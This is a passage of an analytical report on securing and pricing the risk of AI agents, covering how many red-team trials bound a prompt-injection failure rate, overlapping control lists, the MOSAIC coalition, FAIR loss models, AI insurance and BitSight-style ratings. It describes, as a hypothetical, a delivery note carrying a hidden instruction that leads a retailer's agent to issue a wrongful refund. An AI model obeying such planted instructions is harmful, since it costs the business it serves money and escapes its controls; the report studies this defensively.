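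The gateway helps much less when an attacker misuses an approved tool. For example, a customer might attach a delivery note with a hidden instruction to refund $50 for a parcel that arrived. The refund tool is on the list and the amount is under the cap, so the gateway would let the call through. The refund therefore depends on whether the model follows the instruction. The assessor can't determine that from a configuration file, and has to try such attacks and count how often they succeed.

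Suppose the assessor runs 300 independent trials and the agent never pays out wrongly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise that bound to about 1.6%. In general, the 95% upper bound after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. Lowering the bound to 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

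Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on what the agent can do. If the retailer receives 20,000 such messages a year, that rate means 200 wrong refunds and a loss of up to $10,000, which it might accept. The same rate would be alarming for an agent that can transfer $1 million.

The trials also have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. An assessor might run ten attack texts thirty times each. If each text almost always works or almost never does, the repeats add little, and the evidence is worth closer to ten trials than 300. If no attack succeeds in ten trials, the upper bound on the success rate is about 26%.

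Even a large and varied sample of known attacks supports a bound only for attacks like those in it, and a real attacker looks for one that isn't on the tester's list. The bound also applies only to the system tested. The next nightly check detects a changed configuration file, but CIS notes that a model's behaviour shifts with every update, so testers have to repeat the 300 trials after each one.

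A control list can still deal with a model's behaviour in two ways. It can require testing, for example 300 trials from a named set of attacks before each release and every month after that. An assessor can then verify that the company ran the tests and acted on the results, but not that the model is safe. The list can also require companies to enforce as many limits as possible through settings outside the model. If the retailer lowers the refund cap to $20, or has the gateway check that the courier reported the parcel lost, it reduces the damage whatever the model's failure rate. Such settings seem the better choice where a company can use them, because they don't depend on the tester having thought of the right attack.

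### What the candidates have published

Six candidates have published guidance on securing AI. Much of it concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect AI agents to outside tools and data, which Anthropic developed with an open-source community. The table draws mainly on the bodies' own accounts: CIS (2026), OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), OWASP's *AI Exchange* and, for the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026). The details for the Cloud Security Alliance and NIST are less certain because they come from an unsigned summary, State of AI's *OWASP, NIST, and CSA on AI Coding Tool Security*.

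| Body | Main publications | Size or scope |
|---|---|---|
| CIS | Companion guides for language models, AI agents and MCP (April 2026) | Apply the 18 Controls to each |
| OWASP GenAI Security Project | Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 edition; Agent Control Standard (September 2026) | Ten categories of risk; safeguards for agents |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Online guide under constant revision | 383 pages |
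| CoSAI | Paper on MCP security (January 2026) | Nearly forty threats in twelve categories |
| Cloud Security Alliance | AI Controls Matrix (July 2025) | 243 control objectives |
| NIST | Cyber AI Profile (December 2025, not yet final) | Securing AI, defending with AI and countering attacks that use AI |

CIS's guides are the easiest to adopt for a company that already uses the Controls. They explain how the Safeguards in all 18 Controls apply to a system that may behave differently each time, and they keep the implementation groups. They extend a list that was not designed for AI, which is probably the right choice for inventories and access rights, where the old Controls fit well, but a weaker one for behaviour that an assessor has to sample.

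The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, has the most detailed list, a matrix of controls. It also offers organisations a certification, STAR for AI, which its *Industry Leadership* lists next to the matrix. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is linked to insurance instead. Companies using OWASP's top ten have to set their own pass mark.

CoSAI is an industry group whose papers mostly explain threats and how to design against them. After the MCP paper, it published one in May on agents' identities and access rights, according to CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* (2026). In September it published another on applying "zero trust" to AI systems, which means checking every request regardless of who makes it.

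The AI Exchange may have its greatest effect through standards written by other organizations. OWASP claims that the Exchange shaped the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. The second claim is plausible because the Exchange's founder, Rob van der Veer, is a co-editor of the European standard.

NIST's work could influence US agencies the most, but it has moved more slowly. Its control overlays are meant to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI. They were still a proposal in September 2025, when *A Look at the New AI Control Frameworks from NIST and CSA* (Huang, 2025) described them. NIST also has an Agent Standards Initiative, which had no public list of participants in August 2026.

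Security vendors wrote or paid for much of this guidance. Astrix, which sells security for AI agents and the credentials they use, is the principal author of CIS's guides for language models and agents. Sander argues that agents' credentials are where the risk to a company arises, which is partly true, but his company also sells protection for those credentials. Volunteers can review companion guides through CIS's communities, but the announcement of these three is mostly about CIS and the two vendors that coauthored them. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) quotes the head of NeuralTrust, who is proud that his company both sponsored and contributed to OWASP's top ten for agents. None of this shows that the advice is wrong. Vendors see many attacks, and a list written without them would probably be worse, but readers can't easily tell which items would have been included without the vendors'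 involvement.

### The same work, several times over

Guidance on MCP is an example of the duplication. CoSAI published a paper on the protocol in January and CIS published a guide in April, and State of AI also mentions an OWASP top ten for it. CIS's guide covers access to tools, the credentials that agents use and the recording of their actions. CoSAI's categories include access control, supply-chain integrity and "operational visibility". A team that reads both will find many of the same safeguards under different headings and will have to work out whether similar items require the same thing.

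Zenity (2026), which sells security for AI agents, mapped the wider field in August and counted 18 initiatives. Google and Microsoft each took part in ten of them and Anthropic in eight. Seven of the 18 worked on AI agent security: CoSAI, OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance, NIST, the industry consortium MLCommons, the Open Secure AI Alliance and TC260, a Chinese standards committee. Zenity saw no coordination between most of these and warned that their standards could become fixed before anyone reconciled them.

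The count of 18 overstates the duplication. It includes Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws in ordinary software, and Gold Eagle, a federal clearing-house for vulnerabilities. Zenity itself classifies only six of the 18 as mainly writing frameworks and controls.

The count for agents is more accurate, though still imperfect. CoSAI's paper of May and OWASP's standard of September both deal with controlling what agents may do. The Open Secure AI Alliance fits less well, because its *AI security has to be built in the open* describes a shared collection of models, tools and techniques for defenders, which is closer to building software than to writing a standard.

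Some duplication is useful while nobody knows which safeguards work, and Zenity itself doesn't want the initiatives to merge. But users have to translate between the lists and may find that each customer asks for a different one. New bodies don't necessarily help. CoSAI (2024) complained of a "patchwork of guidelines and standards" in its charter, and has since added several documents of its own.

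### MOSAIC's attempt to line up the lists

Zenity proposed a small coordinating body that would track who is working on what and point out duplication early. Such a body already existed. Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination (MOSAIC) is the coalition of CIS, NIST and six other bodies and projects. According to SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026), it formed on 21 April at an invitation-only forum that the OWASP AI Exchange convened and SANS, a security training organisation, co-hosted. CIS announced its membership on 18 May. Four of the seven efforts on Zenity's list for agents are represented in MOSAIC: OWASP, CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance and NIST.

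MOSAIC's first task is to agree on what basic words such as "safety", "security" and "risk" mean, since its members use them differently. It also wants each body to describe its work on a standard "initiative card", so that gaps and overlaps are easier to see. It is not supposed to write another list. MOSAIC's *Roadmap* names agents' identity as the first technical topic, with NIST as convenor. The question is how a system can identify which agent is making a request and on whose authority. In the retailer's case, the gateway has to confirm that a refund request comes from the late-orders agent before it can apply the right list of tools.

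MOSAIC has very little power over its members. MOSAIC's *Collective coordination on AI security standardization* records their decision to stay fully independent, so MOSAIC cannot make CIS reword a Safeguard or stop two members from writing about the same protocol. The roadmap set 1 August as the target date for a charter, which the institutions would approve. Until then, MOSAIC depended on personal commitments by the people at the forum.

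On 9 June, MOSAIC's definitions were still in progress, and OWASP's project page, *MOSAIC*, showed no published releases. It is unclear whether the institutions have since approved the charter. The most tangible result is a shared taxonomy that links terms and controls across standards. The AI Exchange introduced it when MOSAIC was formed and built it on OpenCRE, an open-source platform. A trial version was available in April. The taxonomy could save users much of the work of translating between standards, provided that members keep their own entries up to date.

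On 7 May van der Veer asked OWASP's board to move faster on creating an online home for MOSAIC, because he did not want other members to start one first. In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, van der Veer (2026) called this "OWASP's window of opportunity". He expected MOSAIC to produce at least a map of a few initiatives with some terms to align, and at best to help the field speak with "one voice". His hurry is understandable, but two of the eight founding participants are OWASP projects with their own guidance to promote, so the others may not see OWASP as a neutral host.

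No topic on the June roadmap covers how to sample a model's behaviour. The members could agree on every definition and still disagree on how many trials an agent must pass, which attacks the trials should include and how soon to repeat them after an update. The retailer's agent could then pass under one list and fail under another without having changed.

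## Pricing AI risk: from FAIR to insurers

A control list can require a company to test its AI agent, but it doesn't specify how much to spend on making the agent safer. That depends on how often attacks would succeed and what they would cost. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), the model from the retailer's patching dispute, combines the two into a yearly loss in dollars. The arithmetic works for AI agents as well as for web servers, but the inputs are much harder to find for agents.

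### From attempts to dollars

The Open Group, a standards consortium with more than 800 member organisations, defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* breaks both parts down further, which gives three formulas:

- yearly loss = loss event frequency × loss magnitude
- loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility
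- loss magnitude = primary loss + (probability of secondary loss × size of secondary loss)

A threat event is an attack or accident that could cause harm. A technician tripping over a power cord is a threat event, and it becomes a loss event only if the plug comes out. Susceptibility is the probability that a threat event becomes a loss event. Primary loss covers direct costs, such as investigating the attack and paying staff who cannot work. Secondary loss arises when other people react, for example when customers sue or a regulator imposes a fine.

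Suppose a firm lets an office agent read its email and shared files. All the numbers here are invented. Attackers make 24 prompt-injection attempts a year, and 5% succeed, so the firm can expect 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 loss events a year. Each event costs $80,000 to clean up, with a 20% chance of a further $1.5 million in claims and fines. The average loss magnitude is $80,000 + 0.2 × $1.5 million = $380,000, and the expected yearly loss is 1.2 × $380,000 = $456,000.

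### Why analysts use ranges

The $456,000 is an average, and no actual year will cost that amount. If successful attacks arrive independently at a steady rate, about 30% of years have none, and the median year costs $80,000. In about 21% of years, at least one attack leads to the further $1.5 million. A manager who set aside $456,000 would have more than enough in most years but far too little in a year with that further loss.

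The inputs are uncertain too, so under The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA) Standard*, an analyst gives each one a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. The true value should have at most a 5% chance of falling below the minimum and at most a 5% chance of falling above the maximum. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value for each input, calculates the loss for one imaginary year and repeats this thousands of times. The firm can see how often the loss exceeds, say, its cash reserves.

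Multiplying all the minimums together, and then all the maximums, would give a much wider range than the evidence supports. If three independent inputs each have a 5% chance of falling below their minimums, the chance that all three do is one in 8,000.

O-RT assumes that the number of attempts and their success rate are independent, but they may not be. When someone publishes a working prompt injection, more people try it and a larger share of attempts succeed. Suppose the office agent faces 8 attempts with a 1% success rate in half of all years, and 40 attempts with a 9% success rate in the other half. The averages are still 24 attempts and 5%, but the firm should now expect 1.84 successful attacks a year instead of 1.2, and a yearly loss of about $699,000. A simulation that draws the two inputs separately would underestimate this loss.

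### The answer rests on the success rate

If susceptibility is between 1% and 20%, the yearly loss is between $91,200 and $1.824 million. The firm's lawyers can compare the possible fines with those for ordinary data leaks, but the firm has much less evidence about the agent's susceptibility.

The Open Group describes two ways to estimate susceptibility, one of which compares attackers' capability with a control's strength by placing both on a percentile scale of attackers. A password that resists the weakest 80% of attackers will probably fail against one at the 90th percentile. This scale suits AI agents less well, because a beginner can copy a published jailbreak that took an expert weeks to find.

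The other way is to count how many attempts succeed, which testing can help estimate. If a tester tries 300 varied attacks and 15 succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 3% to 8%. That narrows the estimate of the yearly loss to between about $270,000 and $730,000. As with the retailer's agent, the result holds only for the version tested and for attacks like those in the test.

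Even a wide range can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a filter costs $150,000 a year and would halve the agent's susceptibility. It pays for itself if the current success rate is above about 3.3%, so the test result is nearly enough to decide whether to buy it. The Open Group calls an estimate usefully precise when more precision would not change the decision. An insurer needs more precision because it has to set a price. If it bases its premium on a success rate of 5% and the true rate is 20%, it will pay out $4 for every $1 it collects.

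### A thousand firms and one model

An insurer also has to worry about many customers suffering losses at once. Suppose it covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a loss in any year, so it expects ten losses a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about 3, and a year with more than 20 losses is very rare.

Now suppose all 1,000 firms depend on the same model and every loss comes from its failure. All of them claim in one year out of 100, and none claims in the other years. The insurer still expects an average of ten losses a year, but the standard deviation is about 99. At $380,000 a loss, it would need $3.8 million a year in premiums to cover the average and would owe $380 million in the bad year. It has to hold capital for that year or pay another insurer to take on part of the risk, and its customers bear the cost in both cases.

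A firm's own FAIR analysis would not show the difference, because The Open Group measures risk from the viewpoint of the organisation that bears the loss, and each firm has a 1% chance of a loss in both cases. The insurer's claims record may not show it either, because if all losses come from one model, the chance of ten years without a claim is about 90%.

Real portfolios are somewhere in between. Firms that use the same model give it different tools and limits, and the provider may fix a weakness before attackers reach all of them. To work out where its portfolio falls, an insurer needs to know not only how many customers it has but also which model each customer uses, for what, and whether the customer could switch to another.

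### Who owns FAIR and who sells it

Jack Jones, a former chief information security officer, created FAIR in the early 2000s. The Open Group maintains its two formal standards, publishes them for free, and has certified analysts since 2014. In May 2025 it released new versions of both standards, O-RT 3.1 and O-RA 2.1, according to The Open Group's *Exciting Updates for the Open FAIR Body of Knowledge and Certification Program* (2025). The changes were small and mainly brought FAIR into line with NIST's revised cybersecurity framework.

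The FAIR Institute publishes its own version of the model, which its managing director, Todd Tucker, calls "materially identical" to The Open Group's in *Expanding the FAIR Vision*. The main difference is that the Institute uses "susceptibility" where The Open Group uses "vulnerability", to avoid confusion with software flaws. The Institute has also added standards for analysing controls and for dividing losses into ten categories and 26 subcategories.

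The Institute has had close ties to a seller of FAIR software since its founding. Jones co-founded RiskLens, which sold the software and was the Institute's founding member and technical adviser. Nick Sanna, the Institute's founder and president, was also chief executive of RiskLens. Safe Security bought RiskLens in 2023. In *RiskLens, Technical Advisor to the FAIR Institute, Joins Forces with Safe Security*, Sanna (2023) promised members that the Institute would remain a separate non-profit and keep FAIR open, and announced that Safe's chief executive, Saket Modi, would join its board. According to Paladin Capital Group, an investment firm, Sanna became Safe's president while continuing to lead the Institute.

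Modi is still on the board, according to FAIR Institute's *Leadership*. Most of the 14 directors work outside Safe, at organisations including BNY Mellon, MIT Sloan and MITRE, so Safe does not have a majority. But it also has influence through its funding and its work for the Institute. It supports the working groups, including the one on generative AI, and supplies the analysis for the Institute's public estimates of what major breaches cost, according to FAIR Institute's *FAIR-MAM One Year Out*.

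Other sellers gain from the Institute. Its sponsors include Ostrich Cyber-Risk, which sells software for estimating cyber losses, and C-Risk, which sells FAIR consulting and training. In GlobeNewswire's *FAIR Institute adds Ostrich Cyber-Risk as newest partner sponsor* (2023), Ostrich's chief executive said sponsorship let his company work closely with FAIR users and improve its product.

The conflict of interest matters when someone decides which data and extensions to recommend, or whether the estimates are any good. A company that sells automated estimates has little reason to sponsor a test that might show they are wrong. The conflict doesn't bias the formulas, which anyone can take from The Open Group and run in a spreadsheet.

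### AI guidance without a track record

The Institute's main AI guidance is FAIR-AIR. Jacqueline Lebo of Safe Security wrote the first guide, which the Institute presents in *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*. A company starts with five sources of risk, such as employees using chatbots without approval. It then describes possible losses, quantifies them, identifies what drives them and compares ways to reduce them. The sample result gives a 5% probability that employees will leak sensitive information through a language model in the next year, at a cost of $5 million. The expected loss is therefore $250,000, but this calculation uses single figures for probability and cost, while The Open Group's standard calls for a distribution of losses.

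The FAIR Institute's *Navigating the New Frontier* extends the approach to AI bought from suppliers and covers prompt injection, attacks that reconstruct training data, and errors that occur only sometimes. The Institute presents both guides without comparing their estimates with later losses. Tucker's *FAIR Standards Update* classes FAIR-AIR as best practice, not a standard. A later update, *Building Out the FAIR CRM Framework*, still lists AI risk only as a candidate area for the Institute's wider framework.

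The Institute also lists "FAIR model validation" on its Standards Committee's research agenda. The obvious test is calibration. If analysts give many firms a 10% chance of a loss in a year, about one in ten of those firms should have a loss that year. *Frequency modeling alone can't validate a FAIR estimate*, an article on a commercial cyber-risk site, points out that a single case proves little, because after a huge loss an analyst can always reply that the model had allowed for a rare event. The article adds that most programmes have too few observations for a proper test.

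The number of firms needed is large because serious losses are rare. Among 100 firms, a true annual rate of 1% produces about one loss a year and a rate of 2% produces about two, so nobody could reliably tell the rates apart. Among 2,000 firms, the same rates produce about 20 and 40 losses, which is enough to tell them apart if the losses are independent. If all 2,000 firms use the same model, they may provide little more evidence than a single firm.

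Safe Security tested its own cost model on eight ransomware attacks and reports that the actual cost was within the predicted range every time. It did not know which safeguards the victims had, so it calculated a best case with all of them and a worst case with none. Eight successes out of eight are also compatible with a model that misses 31% of the time. The test covered only the size of losses from ordinary ransomware, so it provides no evidence about how often attacks on AI agents succeed.

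Critics doubted such estimates long before AI agents. In *Modelling cyber risk*, on the trade site Risk.net, Rohan Amin, then JP Morgan's chief information security officer, called modelling a bank's loss from a cyber event "at best, a guess". Risk.net also reported, in *Cyber modelling masks scale of potential losses, study finds*, that a researcher at the EU's securities regulator got wildly different loss estimates by applying different techniques to historical data.

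In *Precise cyber modelling ‘a pipe dream’, expert says*, Jones answers that banks should "get over this notion of precision" and aim for accuracy. In FAIR's terms, an estimate is accurate if the outcome falls within its range, so a wide enough range makes accuracy easy to achieve. The Open Group itself gives the example of estimating an aircraft's wingspan at between 1 and 1,000 feet. But a firm that refuses to estimate its agent's risk still has to decide whether to buy the filter. With FAIR, it can at least see that the decision depends on whether the success rate is above 3.3%, and a guess that people can inspect and test is better than one they can't. Amin's objection is much stronger when someone presents $456,000 to a board as though it were a measurement.

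Academic work has not removed the difficulty. Devdiscourse's *New AI risk framework puts a price tag on algorithmic failures* describes AI-VaR, a model that builds on FAIR. It has separate parts for different kinds of failure, including inaccuracy and attacks that corrupt training data, and combines them into an annual expected loss. It covers more kinds of failure than a pure security model, but each part needs its own failure rate. The name is slightly misleading, because "value at risk" in finance usually means a loss that there is only a small chance of exceeding in a given year. For the office agent, there is a 5% chance of losing more than about $1.74 million in a year, which is almost four times the expected loss.

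### Insurers and AIUC

An insurer that cannot price AI risk can charge a large margin, cap its total payout for any one cause, or exclude AI-related losses from its policies. If an exclusion covers any loss involving AI, the office firm may have no cover for a data leak that its cyber policy would otherwise pay for, but the leak may still be covered if the exclusion applies only to losses from a model's wrong answers. Exclusions protect the insurer from a year in which every customer claims, but they leave customers with the risk and produce no claims data that anyone could use to price it.

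The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wants to insure these losses. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. Fortune (2025) reports that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also invested. AIUC combines insurance with a safety standard, AIUC-1, and independent audits. In its launch announcement, AIUC argued that companies hesitate to use AI agents because they don't know which ones to trust or who will be accountable if something goes wrong.

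AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares the certification's positioning to that of SOC 2, a common type of audit report on a service provider's controls. The article says AIUC-1 covers risks that existing certifications don't, such as unauthorised actions by agents, but that a certificate's weight will depend on the scheme's structure, its governance and whether buyers accept it.

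In February 2026 AIUC issued a policy to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact). Traditional insurers back the policy.

A good argument for having an insurer write the standard is that it pays for the mistake if it certifies unsafe agents, whereas an ordinary certifier still collects its fee. This incentive to be careful weakens as other insurers take on more of the losses. AIUC also gains from more certified customers, so it has a reason to keep the standard easy enough to pass. Outsiders would need to know how much of each loss AIUC bears itself to judge which incentive is stronger.

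AIUC knows that its customers' losses may be linked. In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, it agreed with the Board's account of AI risks, including dependence on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour. But certifying each agent does little about a failure in the model they all share. An insurer has to limit that risk across its whole portfolio, for example by capping the number of customers that depend on one provider.

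### Who has enough claims

Insurers probably don't yet have enough claims to price cover for AI agents the way they price car insurance. AIUC's policy for ElevenLabs was eight months old in October 2026. An insurer with 200 such policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim per year, would expect two claims a year. At that rate, it would take many years to learn whether certified agents cause fewer losses, and both the agents and the certificate would have changed by then.

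Traditional insurers have far more records of ordinary cyber losses, which can help estimate the cost of a data leak once it has happened. Even those records have gaps. The Open Group notes that many organisations do not measure their losses, or count only the easy parts, such as staff hours and replacement equipment. Security ratings can help an insurer compare applicants' ordinary defences, and incident data can supply examples of AI failures, but neither shows how often attacks on a particular agent succeed.

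Frontier developers are better placed to estimate that rate because they can see attempts against their hosted models. However, they may not learn how much a successful attack cost the customer. An insurer sees that cost but not the failed attempts, so to price the office agent's risk, someone would have to combine both kinds of record and note which model version was running at the time.

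## Rating organisations from outside: from BitSight to AI ratings

Security ratings work tolerably for servers because some signs of poor security are visible from the internet. Scanning a company's internet addresses reveals almost nothing about how its AI models behave, so the ratings work much less well for AI systems.

### How BitSight makes a score

BitSight uses public registers and its own techniques to work out which internet addresses and domain names belong to each company. It then assigns each day's observations to the company whose address they came from. *How Bitsight Calculates Security Ratings* (BitSight, 2026) describes two ways of making these observations. BitSight's sensors can catch traffic sent by infected machines in a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Without trying to break in, BitSight also sends harmless probes that show which services a server exposes, which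 software version it runs and whether a known flaw is still open.

The observations feed 26 measures in three groups. Diligence, which includes patching, encryption and exposed services, makes up 70.5% of the score. Infected or misused systems make up 27%, and risky behaviour by employees, such as file sharing, makes up 2.5%. These weights have changed a great deal. IHS Markit's *Cybersecurity Factors*, an older fact sheet, gives 35% for diligence, 55% for compromised systems and 10% for user behaviour. BitSight wants a score of 500 to mean roughly the same from one year to the next, but scores from before and after the change were calculated with different weights.

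For each measure, BitSight adjusts the result for the company's size and ranks it against the results of all the other organisations BitSight rates. The top 10% get an A. BitSight then weights and adds the results, converts the total to a 250–900 scale (of which it uses only 300 to 820) and rounds down to the nearest ten. Finally, it lowers the score of a company that has had a serious breach. The effect of a breach or an infection fades over the following months. An open port counts for 60 days unless BitSight can confirm sooner that the company has closed it.

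Because the score depends on rank, a new kind of malware that infects every company equally does not lower anyone's score. BitSight chose this design to keep scores stable when the threat changes but companies' own performance does not. As a result, a supplier with a steady 700 may be in more danger than it was a year ago. The score suits a retailer choosing between two suppliers, but it is less helpful to an insurer, which needs to know how many claims to expect.

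BitSight rates many of the subscribers who fund it. It also rates Moody's, which partly owns it and distributes its ratings. Moody's became the largest shareholder, with a minority stake, through a 2021 investment that valued BitSight at $2.4 billion, according to CRN's *BitSight Buys Startup VisibleRisk, Gets $250M From Moody's*. Moody's has since built the ratings into several of its own products, according to BitSight. Moody's also uses its own BitSight rating to help manage its security, and discloses the stake when it mentions this.

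### Whose server is it?

A score can be wrong because the rater has attributed systems to the wrong organisation. *Security Ratings 101*, by the security vendor Expanse, explains that correcting such an error can take months because internet registration records are hard to update. A company that hosts systems for its customers may also lose points when a customer neglects security, even though the customer is responsible for it.

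SecurityScorecard, a competitor of BitSight, commissioned a study that found SecurityScorecard attributed 94% of internet addresses to the right organisation. At that rate, a company with 200 addresses on its map could expect about 12 to belong to someone else. BitSight says that small errors in a map usually leave the score unchanged, and that when they do change it, they are as likely to raise it as to lower it. That is reassuring for someone who looks at thousands of companies, but a single company could still get a lower score because its map includes someone else's infected server.

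Other disputes are about responsibility. If a visitor with an infected laptop uses a shop's guest Wi-Fi, BitSight counts the infection against the shop, because the laptop was on the shop's network. A company can have guest networks excluded for a year at a time, according to BitSight's *Investigating and Appealing Diligence Findings*.

Complaints like these led to a set of industry principles in 2017. JPMorgan's Rohan Amin told Reuters, in *US banks, corporations establish principles for cyber risk ratings firms* (2017), that the raters' methods were proprietary and that nobody could see how they arrived at a rating. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings* (2017) lists 42 supporters, among them large banks, Verizon, BitSight and SecurityScorecard. Under the principles:

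- a rated company can see its rating and the data that change it, and can challenge both without being a customer
- raters mark a disputed rating as disputed until they resolve it
- raters validate their methods and give notice before changing them
- a commercial agreement has no direct effect on a rating
- raters do not publicise an individual company's rating

The principles didn't create a body to enforce them and don't require an independent appeal. BitSight's final appeal is to its Policy Review Board, which also governs the scoring method. The independence rule covers commercial agreements but doesn't mention ownership. The rule against publicising ratings protects companies from embarrassment, but it also makes it hard for outside researchers to compare scores with later breaches unless a rater gives them the data.

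Raters still keep the exact formula secret. This has some justification, since a company that knew the formula could fix whatever earned the most points and leave the rest. Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* that telling companies exactly how each possible repair would change their score would gradually reveal the formula. They instead trained a model on 5,188 records from a commercial platform to estimate these changes. Its predictions were least accurate for low-scoring companies, which presumably most need to know what to repair.

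Raters also disagree with each other. For *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*, Keskin and colleagues (2021) asked ten firms to rate the University at Albany, and four agreed to do so without a fee. Three of the four judged the university high-risk, while the fourth, which relies mainly on questionnaires, gave it a high initial score. Firms that reached the same overall verdict still differed on details. BitSight reported probable botnet infections, but RiskRecon gave the university 10 out of 10, the best possible score, for signs of current compromise. One university is a tiny sample, but a customer who had bought only one of these reports would not have known that its findings were in doubt.

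### Do low scores go with more breaches?

BitSight says that organisations with low ratings are more than five times as likely to suffer a breach as those with high ones. It bases this on ratings since 2015 and a database of more than 16,000 breaches and other security incidents. Hanad and colleagues report SecurityScorecard's claim that companies rated F are 13.8 times as likely to be breached as those rated A. The higher ratio doesn't show that SecurityScorecard predicts breaches better, because the ratio depends on how extreme the top and bottom groups are.

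The most informative check comes from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, which had claims data that BitSight could not access. Its *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* compares ratings at the start of each year from 2018 to 2021 with attacks that led a client to notify its insurer or make a claim. The sample covered 12,000 organisations and almost 16,000 company-years, with an incident rate of 2.35%, or roughly 375 incidents.

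| BitSight score | Likelihood of an incident, compared with 750 or more |
|---|---|
| 700–750 | 1.1 times |
| 650–700 | 1.5 times |
| 500–650 | 3.2 times |
| 300–500 | 4.8 times |

This is good evidence that low scores and incidents go together among companies that buy cyber insurance through Marsh McLennan. Companies without insurance may differ. Four of the score's components predicted incidents better than the overall score did, and patching speed was the best predictor. BitSight planned to use this result when it next revised the score, which may partly explain why diligence now counts for so much more.

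Marsh McLennan concluded that the weaknesses increased the risk, but a correlation cannot show that. Slow patching may itself let attackers in, or it may be a sign of an understaffed security team that makes other mistakes. In the second case, a company that hurried to patch before its next rating would improve its score without becoming much safer.

The study names no funder and ends with a promotional description of BitSight. BitSight's *Marsh McLennan Study*, a summary for customers, says the study compared 365,000 organisations. BitSight supplied ratings for that many, but Marsh McLennan could match only about one in thirty of them with its clients.

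BitSight also cites the data company IHS Markit as an independent validator. IHS Markit found that the ratings predicted breaches, and that a breached company's shares did 0.44% worse than expected over the next ten days. But it published these findings while introducing investment data it had developed with BitSight. *Risky Business* (Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) used 3.2 billion BitSight measurements of nearly 37,000 organisations and found that badly configured encryption, exposed insecure services and file sharing were associated with more botnet infections. Infections are earlier and much more common events than breaches that end in a claim. Jay Jacobs also worked at BitSight. All of this research depended on BitSight for the ratings or measurements, so none of it is fully independent.

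### Right 7.5% of the time

A fivefold difference in risk sounds like enough to pick out the suppliers that will be breached. An example with invented figures shows why it isn't. A retailer has 1,000 suppliers, of which 20 will be breached next year. A rater labels some of them "poor":

| | Breached | Not breached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "poor" | 8 | 98 | 106 |
| Not labelled "poor" | 12 | 882 | 894 |

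Of the 106 suppliers labelled "poor", 8 will be breached, or about 7.5%, compared with 2% of all suppliers and about 1.3% of those without the label. The "poor" suppliers are therefore 5.6 times as likely to be breached as the rest, slightly better than the ratio BitSight advertises. But 98 of the 106 warnings are false alarms, and 12 of the 20 breaches happen at suppliers the rater did not flag.

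The label is still useful. If the retailer has time to question 106 suppliers about their security, choosing those with the label will include eight of the twenty that will be breached, while a random choice would include about two. But it would be a mistake to cancel those 106 contracts or to stop watching the other 894 suppliers.

Warnings are right less often when breaches are rarer. If only five of the 1,000 suppliers were going to be breached and the rater were otherwise just as accurate, the label would be right about 2% of the time. A breach rate that low is realistic, as the breach frequencies in IHS Markit's fact sheet are below 1% in every rating band.

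Customers already seem to want more than a number. Forrester (2024), a research firm that reviews the raters, said trust was the main thing their products had lacked. In *Cyber Risk Ratings Fade Out; Actionable Intelligence Takes The Spotlight* (2026), the firm expects ratings to lose influence as customers use the underlying data to decide what to fix first.

### What an outsider can see of an AI system

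In the example of the retailer's AI agent for late orders, a BitSight-style scan could find a model server that the retailer had left open to the internet, identify its software version and match it to a CVE number. This would catch the memory bug in the open-source library, but it would not reveal whether the agent obeys a hidden instruction in a delivery note. If the model runs on the provider's computers, a scan of the retailer's addresses won't find it.

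BitSight's own AI publications still deal with conventional security. *Defending Against Autonomous AI Attacks at Scale* (2026) is about attackers who use AI against ordinary networks. It includes exposed AI tools among the things a company should discover, but offers no score for an AI system. *Is Your Security Program Ready for AI-Powered Attackers?* (2026) asks companies to mark themselves from 0 to 4 on seven aspects of security. A company can use it as a checklist, but it is hardly a neutral measure, because BitSight lists one of its own products as a source of evidence for the top mark on all seven.

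Repeated attack tests come closer to what the retailer wants to know. The tester opens an account with a provider, sends thousands of hostile inputs and counts the failures. A tester needs about 2,300 independent trials on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% and a 2% failure rate. The provider can also see the inputs and could train its next model to refuse those specific ones. The tests cover only the provider's model, while the retailer's risk also depends on the retailer's own tools and refund cap.

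The third method is to score the safety policies, test reports and commitments that a company publishes. The rater needs no inside access and can cover matters that no attack test would reveal, such as whether employees can safely report a problem. But a company can earn points for a well-written policy even if nobody follows it, and checking whether people do would take an auditor with inside access.

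### Four candidates, three methods

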